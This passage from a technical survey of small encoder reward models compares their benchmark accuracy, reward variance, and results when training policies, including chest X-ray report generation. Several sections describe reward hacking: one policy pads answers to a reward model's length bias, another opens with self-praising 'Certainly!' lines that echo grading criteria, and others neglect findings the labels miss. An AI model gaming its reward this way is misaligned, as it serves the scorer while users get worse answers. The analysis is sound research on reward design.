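The 81.8% is the best single result, from the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The three generative reward models in the study average about 65% over both languages, and the weakest got 50.3% in Chinese and 56.8% in English. One of the classifiers, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, about the same as a generative model twice its size. The classifier average includes a model built for mathematics, and the largest classifier's English results nearly match that model's, which looks like an error in the table. Leaving out both would raise the average only to about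 55%, so the main finding still holds.

Reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while the non-reasoning Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's strengths probably come from combining reasoning with training on preferences, but results from the other two RM-R1 models show that this combination doesn't always work.

### How both results can hold

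Long-form RewardBench and WritingPreferenceBench both include Skywork classifiers with 8 billion parameters, built on the same Llama model. On the writing items in Long-form RewardBench, the classifier picked the best of four answers 73.8% of the time. This implies that it would score the best answer above a single weaker one between 74% and about 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, the figure would be 90%, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73. On WritingPreferenceBench, the classifier picked the better of two texts 53.1% of the time in English and 52.0% in Chinese.

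The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of judgment. In Long-form RewardBench, LLMs chose the winners, which are often more complete, longer, or written by a much stronger model. In WritingPreferenceBench, both texts are competent and people chose the more original one. A classifier can be good at spotting weak answers but barely able to tell which of two competent texts is more original. The human labels on WritingPreferenceBench are probably also noisier, which would lower the highest score any model could reach, although the best model's score implies that the labels are still fairly predictable.

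Reinforcement learning needs both abilities at different times. Early in training, some of a policy's answers ignore the instruction or stop halfway, and a classifier can catch those. Later, most answers in a GRPO group are competent. They also come from one model, so the classifier can't use differences in authorship to rank them. These groups look more like the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, and a classifier may rank the answers in them almost at random.

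### Encoders and decoders of the same size

The classifiers in both benchmarks are decoders, and an encoder of the same size might do better or worse. The cleanest comparison is *Seq vs Seq* (2025), in which Weller, Ricci and colleagues trained the Ettin models, encoders and decoders in matching sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models of each size have the same dimensions, data and training recipe. The only differences are that the encoder reads in both directions and learned to fill in hidden words, while the decoder reads left to right and learned to predict the next word.

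On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Weller and colleagues also converted decoders into encoders with another 50 billion tokens of training, but the models' MNLI scores hardly changed. These results are relevant to a scorer like PrefBERT because comparing an answer with a reference partly involves checking whether one supports the other. But MNLI sentences are short, and Weller and colleagues did not test reward modelling.

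The decoders were much better on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the encoders, which had to produce answers by filling in masked words one at a time. Still, a scorer with no reference answer needs factual knowledge to notice that a confident sentence is false, so an encoder's advantage in classification might not extend to scoring without a reference.

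In *UltraBERT-JEV*, Mohapatra (2026) compared fine-tuned models on choosing among fixed options, such as the correct answer to a question about a document. The training set had 13,000 examples from 13 datasets. An encoder with 380 million parameters got 69.7% to 72.1% right, depending on how it scored the options. A decoder with 600 million parameters got 67.6%, and one with 4 billion got 77.3%. On six benchmarks from outside the training data, the larger decoder's lead over the encoder grew to about 14 points (73.5% against at most 59.6%). This suggests that a small encoder may become a less reliable reward model during reinforcement learning, as the policy's answers grow less like the reward model's training data.

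Mohapatra's encoder fills in a masked word beside each option, much as TinyRM does for two answers, so TinyRM might share its two practical problems. Shuffling the options changed the encoder's choice in 14% to 17% of cases. Storing its weights in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, changed its accuracy on one long-document dataset by up to 8 points. Anyone who runs such an encoder in bf16 alongside a policy should check that the format doesn't change its rankings.

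For preferences between answers, Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, fine-tuned a range of encoders and tested them on the original RewardBench, where the answers are mostly short:

| Encoder family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.4 (110 million) | 62.6 (334 million) |
| ModernBERT | 68.0 (149 million) | 72.8 (395 million) |
| Ettin | 70.3 (149 million) | 76.7 (395 million) |
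| UltraBERT | 73.0 (152 million) | 78.8 (380 million) |

The smaller UltraBERT matches the larger ModernBERT, so better pretraining helped about as much as extra size. But training on more text alone is unlikely to add much. Park and colleagues found that encoders stopped improving on classification tasks after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, in experiments with up to 8.8 trillion.

For comparison, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists public decoder reward models with 2 and 3 billion parameters that score 88.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, and another with 2 billion that scores only 65.4. The ten-point gap between the best encoder and the good small decoders gives a fair idea of what a developer gives up by choosing one of today's general-purpose encoders, but it doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone, because all these models learned from different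 data.

### How much of the answer fits

Longformer, the older encoder that Wu and colleagues used for segment rewards, accepts up to 4,096 tokens. The Ettin models were trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, about the same as the 8,192 that Warner and colleagues report for ModernBERT. UltraBERT accepts up to about 32,000.

The average correct reasoning solution in Long-form RewardBench has 6,182 tokens, which leaves about 2,000 of ModernBERT's 8,192 tokens for the prompt and a reference. When a text is too long, software usually cuts off the end. The policy then gets no penalty for a bad conclusion and could learn to neglect its conclusions. Scoring the text in chunks avoids this, but then no single pass can detect a contradiction between chunks.

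Nearly everything in the benchmark fits in UltraBERT's context window, but Park and colleagues tested it on long inputs for retrieval, not for judging quality. The evidence for ModernBERT has the same gap.

### From static accuracy to a trained policy

An encoder with 75% static accuracy may not give better training results than one with 70%. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy predicts usefulness, though with decoders rather than encoders. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. A model's accuracy correlated strongly with its usefulness in best-of-n, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For PPO training, they describe the benchmark more cautiously, as a helpful signal, and warn that the highest-scoring reward model will not necessarily produce a good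 policy.

One reason they give is that training can go significantly worse if the reward model and the policy don't come from the same lineage, for example if one started from Llama and the other didn't. An encoder almost never shares a lineage with the policy. Their experiments don't show whether this hurts encoders similarly, but the risk is a reason not to choose an encoder by benchmark rank alone.

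Generative reward models have a similar problem. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of their verdicts was only weakly related to how well policies did after training. A stricter score that also considers whether the reasons for the verdict were sound had a correlation of 0.947 with training results on one benchmark. *R-Align* suggests that many correct verdicts come from superficial cues, which stop working once the policy changes. An encoder gives no reasons to check, so developers would have to look for superficial cues in other ways, such as editing answers and seeing how the score changes.

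Some of the disagreement may come from the benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate considerably better with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. A test plausibly predicts training better when its pairs resemble the ones the reward model will judge.

### The accuracy paradox

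In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, one of the few studies of this question that uses encoders, the best policy on every task came from a reward model of moderate accuracy, not the most accurate one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained Longformer reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness on the same long-form question-answering data as Wu and colleagues. They saved each reward model at many points during its training, with accuracies ranging from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these versions to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO.

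Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, and that moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. In the relevance task, the reward model that produced the best language model gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. The pattern was not consistent, since in the factuality task the best reward model gave less variable rewards than the most accurate one.

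These results call for caution, partly because three other reward models, rather than humans, judged the policies. Their accuracies ranged from 70% to 78%, and the one that judged relevance was hardly better than the best of the models under test. That flaw should, if anything, have favoured the most accurate reward models, which presumably agree with the judges most often. Selection is a more serious problem. Each training run involves some luck, so if there are many moderately accurate versions and only one most accurate version, the best run will probably come from the larger group even if accuracy makes no difference. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report mostly surface plots and list a single random seed, so it's hard to rule this out. The answers were also at most 200 tokens long. The study is decent evidence that a few extra points of accuracy don't guarantee a better policy, but weak evidence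 that they do harm.

### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on overfitting. Accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score, while training depends on how much higher that score is. They measure this spread with reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the mean score over the policy's answers to a prompt.

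Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. Their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the average quality is 0.5. One scorer ranks all three correctly but gives them almost the same score. The other confuses B and C but scores A well above both.

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
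| Flat scorer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Spread-out scorer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

In the simplest form of policy training, each answer has an adjustable number that determines its probability, and one step changes that number by

change = step size × probability × (score − average score)

With a step size of 1, the flat scorer raises A's number by 1/3 × 0.01, or 0.003, and the spread-out scorer raises it by 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.167. After one step, the probability of A is 33.4% with the flat scorer and 39.1% with the spread-out one. Average true quality rises from 0.5 to 0.501 with the flat scorer and to 0.541 with the spread-out one, so the spread-out scorer improves the policy about 37 times as much, even though it is less accurate.

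Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the gaps between scores shrink to a tenth, the variance shrinks to a hundredth, and this minimum time becomes about 4.6 times as long. For simplified policies like the one in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast, and that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

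To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several decoder reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. Five of the reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy itself. A sixth used the gold scores with the gaps between them reduced but their order unchanged.

| Training data from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
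|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Squeezed gold scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Despite its perfect accuracy, the squeezed scorer improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate scorers did. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial squeezed scorer, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. Variance and accuracy together predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

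The two accuracy columns may be more useful to a developer than the theory. An ordinary benchmark measures accuracy on other models' answers, and here it would have ranked the five trained reward models in almost exactly the reverse order of their training success.

High variance doesn't help without accuracy, though. In another experiment, a 2-billion-parameter reward model with poor accuracy had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but the gold reward did not rise to match. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because errors in the reward have more time to harm the policy. In best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

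GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would give the flat scorer in the example about the same influence as the spread-out one. But if irrelevant changes in wording also move the flat scorer's scores by around 0.01, it will rank A above B only about three quarters of the time. In GRPO, a flat scorer is therefore more likely to make training noisy than slow.

Encoders trained on ratings may be especially prone to giving scores that barely vary. Under a squared-error loss, an uncertain model minimizes its expected error by predicting the average rating, so an encoder that can't tell good essays from mediocre ones will tend to score them all near the average. Developers can check for this before a training run by sampling several answers per prompt from the actual policy, comparing the spread of scores within a prompt to the shift that a harmless rewording causes, and having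 people label a few hundred pairs of answers.

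## When does a domain-specific encoder beat a general reward model?

The best general-purpose encoder in Park and colleagues' tests trailed good small decoders by about ten points on RewardBench. Training an encoder for a single kind of text can close that gap, and sometimes reverse it. A network of 400 million parameters can't hold as much knowledge as one of 70 billion, but checking Python code or a chest X-ray report may need only a small part of that knowledge. Researchers have tested specialist encoders on individual RewardBench categories and on literary writing, but only as judges. In radiology, several groups have also used a specialist encoder as the reward model when training policies.

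### One encoder for each domain

Pan trained separate TinyRM encoders for chat, reasoning (mathematics and code) and safety (when to refuse a harmful request), then trained another on the combined data. All started from ModernBERT. The table lists their accuracy on RewardBench beside that of other models.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM specialists, 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
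| TinyRM specialists, 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM for all domains, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM reward model, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

The larger reasoning specialist matches a Llama reward model 175 times its size, while the safety specialist trails that model by 3.5 points and the chat specialist by 11. Pan cut the chat gap to about six points, with a score of 83.9, by first training the encoder on ordinary conversations. This fits Pan's suggestion that decoders do well on chat because their developers have fine-tuned them on conversations. Pan also attributes the gap to a shortage of good public preference data. The chat specialist had about 182,000 training pairs, more than three times as many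 as the reasoning specialist, so the quality of the pairs is probably a bigger problem than their number.

The comparison with Llama favors TinyRM, which reads both answers together and can look for the difference between them. In the official test, a reward model has to score each answer without seeing the other. The comparison among the TinyRM models avoids this problem. Specializing the 400-million-parameter encoder added 10.8 points on average, more than the 8 points that the specialists gained from the increase in size. Even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat the larger all-domain model on chat and reasoning and nearly matched it on safety.

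Some of those 10.8 points may come from better tuning. Pan chose the learning rate and the number of frozen layers separately for each specialist, and used DoRA only for reasoning. The all-domain model had to use the same settings for every domain, and about 65% of its training pairs were chat, while only 20% were reasoning. A more balanced mixture might have raised its score. Still, its 75.6 looks typical for a general encoder, since the ModernBERT-Large that Park and colleagues fine-tuned scored 72.8.

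Pan tried to combine the specialist encoders into one model by averaging their weights, but no averaged model did well in every domain. A developer who wants the 86.4 score therefore has to store three encoders and know which one to use for each prompt.

The OpenAssistant model, an older encoder, does better on chat than Pan's chat specialist. On reasoning it gets 38.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must be favoring some feature of the text that tends to accompany wrong answers in these pairs. A specialist trained on 54,600 reasoning pairs could learn to treat such a feature as a sign of a wrong answer, so its 91.2% doesn't prove that it can follow a mathematical argument.

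### Writing quality from 1,000 edited paragraphs

Skywork-8B, a decoder classifier, scores 93% on RewardBench but only 60.5% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled from 4,729 pairs of texts in five datasets. The version of their encoder, WQRM, that learned from both comparisons and scores reaches 74.3% after training on 1,000 expert-edited paragraphs. Their best Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on the same paragraphs reaches 70.2%.

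| Dataset | What it compares | WQRM | Llama 70B | Skywork-8B | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors and AI imitations | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice | Short stories, mostly AI against AI | 80.6 | 80.5 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 56.2 |
| LAMP | AI paragraphs, raw and edited | 72.6 | 74.9 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and student imitations | 67.3 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
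| LM Arena | AI against AI, judged by the public | 51.0 | 52.8 | 55.8 | 48.4 | 55.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 65.0 | 40.9 |

WQRM's lead over Llama comes entirely from Style Mimic, which has only 150 distinct pairs. On the other four datasets, Llama averages 77.1% and WQRM 76.0%.

The two models were also trained differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues updated every weight in the encoder but trained Llama with low-rank tuning, which updates only small add-on matrices. Llama also had to write its verdict as text, while the encoder learned to reduce the error in its scores directly. These differences seem to have mattered a great deal for scoring single paragraphs, where the encoder averaged 73.4% and Llama 47.9%. The best Llama version also needed training on explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chakrabarty and colleagues name low-rank tuning and the loss function as possible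 reasons for the gap. A fairer comparison would use a large decoder with a scoring layer, trained on the same edits. Their result shows that a small encoder can do this job well enough, but it doesn't show that encoders learn it better than decoders.

The version of WQRM trained only on scores reaches 73.4%. It suits GRPO best and loses less than a point of accuracy.

### Is it quality or AI style?

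An encoder that only learned to spot AI phrasing would fit WQRM's training pairs fairly well, because each pair consists of raw AI output and a human edit of it.

It would also do fairly well on the benchmark. Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text, averages 65.0%, higher than Skywork and every LLM that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. The Synthetic Mirror dataset practically guarantees this result because its labels assume that the published author wrote the better text, without anyone having compared the two. GPT-4o gets 7.5% on that dataset because it nearly always picks the AI imitation.

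But AI detection can't fully explain WQRM's score. WQRM beats Pangram by 16 points on LAMP and by 20 on Style Mimic, where humans wrote both texts. Its lead over Skywork doesn't depend on Synthetic Mirror either, since Skywork also does well there. Without that dataset, the lead grows from 14 points to 15.

The LM Arena result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use WQRM as a reward. Over 1,959 pairs, WQRM's 51.0% accuracy is indistinguishable from guessing, and Skywork scores almost five points higher. The labels are noisy, and no model in the study reached 60%. But AI wrote all of these texts, as in a GRPO group, so the ability to tell human writing from AI writing doesn't help.

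WQRM also has an upper limit, because its training data didn't fully teach it to reward high-quality human writing, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. Before using it to compare LLMs with award-winning authors, they retrained it with 100 added paragraphs by such authors, all labelled 10 out of 10, and 80 by students who had published in literary magazines, all labelled 7.5. If a policy learned to write much better than WQRM's training examples, WQRM would again need new labels.

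### Picking one revision out of twenty

Chakrabarty and colleagues then checked whether professional writers agreed with WQRM's choices. They collected 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama, covering fiction, non-fiction and product marketing, and had fine-tuned editing models write 20 revisions of each. They threw out any revision that scored lower than its draft. Nine writers then ranked each draft against its highest-scoring revision and a random one of the other remaining revisions, with three writers ranking each set of texts.

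The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Since a random revision was only slightly better than the draft, most of the improvement came from selecting the revision by score. Overall, the writers' preferences matched WQRM's scores 66% of the time, rising to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point on the 10-point scale. An individual writer's preference matched the scores 55% of the time when they differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points.

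Small score differences therefore mean little. This is a minor problem for best-of-20, where the winner often scores far above a typical candidate, but it could be a serious one for GRPO groups whose scores all lie within half a point of each other.

The study tested WQRM for selecting revisions, not for reinforcement learning. The editing models had never trained against WQRM, so their revisions had no particular tendency to exploit its mistakes, but a policy trained against it might develop one.

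### Radiology reports

Chest X-ray reporting provides a test with reinforcement learning. The policy is a vision-language model that takes an X-ray and writes a report, usually about a paragraph of findings. This is short for long-form generation, but a report can contain many separate claims and can be worded correctly in more than one way.

CheXbert is a BERT classifier that reads a report and marks which of 14 observations it contains, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. To turn the labels into a reward, the trainer runs CheXbert on the policy's report and on a radiologist's report for the same image, then computes

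F1 = 2 × shared positive labels / (positive labels in one report + positive labels in the other)

Suppose the radiologist reported edema, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, and the policy reported edema, pleural effusion and pneumonia. They share two labels, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. If the policy drops the false pneumonia, F1 rises to 4/5, or 0.80. If it then adds the enlarged heart, F1 rises to 1.

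CheXbert only detects 14 observations in a radiology report, and a formula turns those labels into a reward. It doesn't have to judge whether the report is good, which is probably the main reason such an old and small encoder is still used as a reward in 2026.

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, used this F1 as the main reward for a 3-billion-parameter policy. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest public dataset for the task, F1 was 0.385 after supervised training and 0.507 after GRPO. It reached 0.516 when they gave more weight to the words that most affected CheXbert's labels. They found those words by computing gradients through CheXbert, which measure how strongly its output responds to a small change in each input token. A trainer can get these gradients with little compute from a small open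 encoder, but not from an LLM judge behind a commercial interface.

The scores were also so coarse that in 35.5% of groups, all eight reports received the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from those groups. Training on only the 20% of images where the policy's diagnoses varied most cut this share to 16.9%, and F1 still reached 0.516.

Such a reward doesn't always work. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) report in *REVA-PO* that using F1 on CheXpert labels, the scheme CheXbert also uses, consistently made their policy collapse early in training. They attribute the collapse to the large spread of rewards within each group. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a large spread shouldn't make the updates larger. A better explanation may be that F1 changes abruptly, since one changed label can move it by a third, and they sampled only four reports per image.

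They switched to BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences shared with the radiologist's report, and still reached an F1 of 0.506. The scores don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two studies differ in other ways. For example, Guo and colleagues added a stage that gave the policy a disease classifier's predictions. Even so, a specialist encoder may add less than expected when every prompt comes with a good reference written in a standard style.

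### What CheXbert doesn't measure

CheXbert's 14 labels omit most of what a report contains, including which lung has fluid in it and how much. Converting its output to yes or no loses more detail. In *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), an uncertain finding counts as positive, and a finding the report never mentions counts the same as one it rules out. "Possible pneumonia" therefore gets the same reward as "severe pneumonia", and stating that the patient has no collapsed lung doesn't increase the policy's reward.

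Some evidence suggests that policies learn to neglect what the labels omit. When Lu and colleagues rewarded F1 alone, BLEU-4 fell to 0.046, about half its value after supervised training. Adding a reward for shared two-word sequences late in training brought it back to 0.097 without lowering F1. Less overlap in wording isn't necessarily bad for patients, but there were also differences on other measures that didn't show up in the CheXbert scores. Two policies with the same F1 of 0.516 scored 0.311 and 0.258 on GREEN, which weighs correct findings against clinically significant errors, including errors of location and severity. Lu and colleagues don't give a GREEN score for the policy before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether training lowered it. They also used CheXbert to grade the final reports, so a policy that had learned to exploit CheXbert's mistakes would have scored higher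 on the test too.

Expert ratings are a better check. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called ARIVE with CheXbert rewards, a reward for looking at the right regions of the image, and a reward for matching the clinical terms and relations in the reference report. ARIVE's F1 on the 14 CheXbert labels was 0.603, against 0.535 for Qwen3.5, a general model with 397 billion parameters. But a radiologist who graded 100 reports from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, gave the two almost the same average score, 3.47 out of 5 for ARIVE and 3.51 for Qwen3.5.

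ARIVE's reports did agree more closely with the references. Of the observations it reported, 81.1% also appeared in the reference, compared with 57.3% for Qwen3.5. The radiologist apparently gave this agreement less weight than it has in the metric, possibly because the references are imperfect and averaged only 3.88 themselves. One radiologist's judgment is not strong evidence, but it suggests that a large lead on CheXbert's labels can disappear when an expert reads the reports.

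Most recent systems deal with the omissions by combining CheXbert with other rewards. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used a mixture that includes the similarity between CheXbert's vectors for the two reports. Their policy's GREEN score rose from 29.1 to 32.7 (on a scale of 100), and ARIVE's rose from 0.320 to 0.360, although GREEN was not part of either reward. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter combination that rewards a correct finding only if the policy also locates the right part of the image.

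An LLM judge can cover some of what remains. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's UniRG-CXR, whose reward combines several automatic metrics with a count of clinical errors by GPT-4. Errors per report fell steadily during training when the reward included this count, but fluctuated with no lasting improvement when it didn't. The evaluation used the same GPT-4 count, which favours the version trained on it. But four radiologists also rated the full system above GPT-5 and two medical models, so the combined reward evidently produced real improvements.

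Dropping the encoder altogether also hurts performance. *EditGRPO* (2025) compares reward mixtures on a smaller X-ray dataset. When two other clinical metrics were the only rewards, F1 averaged equally over CheXbert's 14 labels fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding a CheXbert reward raised it to 6.1%, with only small losses on the other metrics.

### Leaving the domain

A specialist model's domain includes its labelling scheme as well as its subject. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) describes a policy trained to name the CheXpert labels for an X-ray. The reward compared its answers with the correct labels, without an encoder. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's F1 from 0.282 to 0.346 on images from a different hospital with the same 14 labels. On a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, however, the version before reinforcement learning did best. The policy seems to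 have adapted to the label scheme and lost some of its more general skill.

The policy that Lu and colleagues trained did transfer to reports from a new source, where its F1 of 0.230 was slightly better than the previous best of 0.225. But CheXbert graded that test too, so the criteria hadn't changed.

In a run that covers several domains, the trainer also has to send each answer to the right specialist, though it can tolerate some mistakes. If the wrong TinyRM specialist judged reasoning pairs no better than chance, misrouting 10% of them would lower reasoning accuracy from 91.2% to 87.1%, and misrouting about 35% would lower it to the all-domain model's 76.7%. If the wrong specialist did as badly as the OpenAssistant encoder, misrouting about 28% would be enough. Error rates that high are unlikely because training prompts usually come from datasets whose subject the developer knows. It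 is harder to route prompts that belong to two domains, such as a chemistry question where a good answer needs both correct reasoning and a decision about what to leave out.

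## What happens when a larger model is trained against an encoder?

Scoring answers to general questions is harder than recognising 14 findings in an X-ray report. The most direct test of a small encoder on this task comes from Li and colleagues, who used PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter encoder, to train policies 10 and 20 times its size. Other researchers have trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters against small scorers. All of these policies improved on some measure, but that measure was usually another language model's rating, and in one case it was the score from the encoder used to train the policy.

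### One training recipe, four rewards

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They made one pass through about 29,500 prompts from three datasets and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens.

Only the reward differed between runs. One used PrefBERT, two used the older similarity measures ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and the fourth used GRM-llama-3B, a 3-billion-parameter decoder reward model that scores an answer without a reference. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Qwen models directly on the reference answers, with no reinforcement learning.

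With access to the reference, GPT-4 then rated the answers to more than 3,300 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. People rated a much smaller sample on the same scale.

| Model | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer | Answers with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| Trained with the 3B reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |
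| Trained with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
| Trained with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16% |
| Qwen 72B, untouched | 4.13 | 3.61 | 220 | 47% |

By GPT-4's ratings, PrefBERT did about as well as a reward model 20 times its size. Training with PrefBERT raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's score from 3.21 to 3.74, and training with the larger reward model raised it to 3.79. Both scores were higher than the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's 3.69. Training with the similarity measures lowered the ratings of both the smaller and larger policies, and the smaller policy fell to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore.

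Fine-tuning on the references did the most damage. Many of them are casual Reddit posts, and the fine-tuned policy learned to write in the same style, sometimes answering a question with "I don't know". PrefBERT used the same references, but the policy trained with it could write better answers than the references as long as the encoder scored them highly.

### A reward model that paid for length

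People gave different ratings to two policies that GPT-4 rated equally. The policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter reward model averaged 710 words per answer, nearly four times as many as before training, and people rated it well below the untrained model. Its answers had reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60, after which its reward levelled off. Answers from the policy trained with PrefBERT grew by only a third.

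PrefBERT's advantage over the decoder may come largely from the reference it received with every answer, rather than from being an encoder. The references averaged 185 words, so a 700-word answer would look very different from one. The decoder received no reference, so if it had learned to associate length with quality, nothing in its input would have corrected it. Li and colleagues didn't try a decoder that also reads the reference, or a simple length penalty, either of which might have removed most of the gap.

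They also didn't use an LLM judge or any scorer of around 7 billion parameters as a reward, because they lacked the computing resources. They suspect that a stronger evaluator would produce better policies. The experiment therefore compares PrefBERT with two metrics that need little compute and one verbose decoder, but doesn't show how PrefBERT would compare with the compute-intensive evaluators it is meant to replace.

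### Checking the human ratings

Four of the paper's authors did the human rating without seeing the models' names. This blinding is weak, because someone who has worked on the project for months can probably recognise a 710-word answer or one in PrefBERT's distinctive style.

The reported results for PrefBERT's policy are also inconsistent. It scored 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three datasets, so its overall average should lie between 3.5 and 3.6, but Li and colleagues give 3.36. Similarly, 60%, 55% and 55% of its answers earned at least a 4 on the three datasets, but they give 51% overall. The overall figures for the other six models all lie within the range of their scores on each dataset.

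The sample may also be smaller than the 150 prompts, 50 from each dataset, that Li and colleagues describe. Shares such as 55% and 47.5% can't come from 50 answers. Five of the seven overall shares match a whole number out of 82 (for example, 31 of 82 is 37.80%, and 11 of 82 is 13.41%), so the published ratings probably cover about 82 prompts.

These problems matter most for the comparison with ROUGE-L. PrefBERT's policy leads by only 0.05 points in the overall averages, and chance could easily shift an average of 82 ratings by 0.1. The separate dataset scores imply a lead of about 0.3, which would be a modest but real improvement. The main evidence for PrefBERT over ROUGE-L is therefore GPT-4's ratings, which show a gap of 0.6 points over thousands of prompts. But GPT-4 also misrated the verbose policy, so its ratings aren't decisive.

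The verbose policy's low rating is much more reliable. The policy scored 0.8 points below PrefBERT's, a gap too large for the inconsistent averages or the smaller sample to account for.

### What PrefBERT's policy learned to write

After training with PrefBERT, 81% of the policy's answers contained Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points, up from 29%. Annotators often found such answers easier to read, so some of this change may be a real improvement. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which people liked best, used Markdown in fewer than half of its answers.

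The openings are harder to defend. Li and colleagues print five answers by this policy, and all five begin with "Certainly!" and a sentence praising the answer that follows. One describes the coming breakdown as one that "meticulously follows the request, ensuring clarity, organization, depth, and insight". The training prompt listed clarity, organisation and conciseness among its criteria, so the policy may have learned to describe its answers in these terms as well as to optimise for the criteria. Five examples are too few to show how common such openings are. If they are common, GRPO would not remove them, because an opening shared by every answer in a group gives none of them an advantage.

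Li and colleagues examined 26 cases where the raters preferred the policy trained with PrefBERT to the untrained one. They attributed the improvement to better tone and better compliance with instructions, such as a request for two sentences. The better compliance is surprising because PrefBERT never sees the instruction.

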